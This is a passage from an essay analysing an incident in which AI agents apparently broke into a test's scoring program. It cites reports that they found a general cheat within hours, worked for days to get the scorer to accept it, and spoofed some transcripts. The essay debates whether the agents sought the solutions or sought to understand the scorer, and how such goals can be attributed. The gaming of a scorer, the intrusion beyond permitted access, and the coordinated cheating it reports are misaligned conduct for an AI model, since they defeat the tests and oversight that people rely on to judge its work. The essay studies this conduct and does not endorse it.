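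The Decoder had earlier reported OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. METR instead concluded, as noze reports, that the agents seem to have wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), makes this more plausible. It reports that the agents found a general way of cheating within four hours, then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept their cheats. They therefore had good reason to find out what the scorer checked and little reason to steal individual solutions.

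This attribution is an inference, in the spirit of Dennett, to the goal that best explains a long record of what the agents did and what they wrote to one another and to themselves. It did not use Φ. For transformers, written reasoning is better evidence than one might expect, because the text also carries information from one pass to the next. An agent that writes down a plan will read it before its next step. But it need not follow the plan, and what happens within a pass may never appear in the text. The record was also not entirely reliable, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

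The kind of experiment Kenton and colleagues describe could test the attribution. If the agents had been told exactly how the scorer worked, those that wanted to understand it would have had no reason to break in, while those that wanted the solutions would still have had one. Some 500 of the agents did not join the attack, so the goal belongs at most to those that did, or to the group they formed. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to ask how such "motives" arise from training and deployment. That would add evidence about the agents' history that a one-week record cannot provide.

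An accurate attribution of goals is enough to predict what similar agents will do. Whatever they believe about Φ, engineers who expect agents to probe a scorer can limit what those agents can reach. Scientific American makes the same point about a future AI whose goal conflicts with human welfare: the danger would be just as great if it pursued that goal "mindlessly". Whether failing the test could be bad for the agents themselves is a separate question, and the answer would affect how people ought to treat them. The messages can't settle that question, because the same software would have written them on any hardware, including hardware for which IIT implies a different answer.
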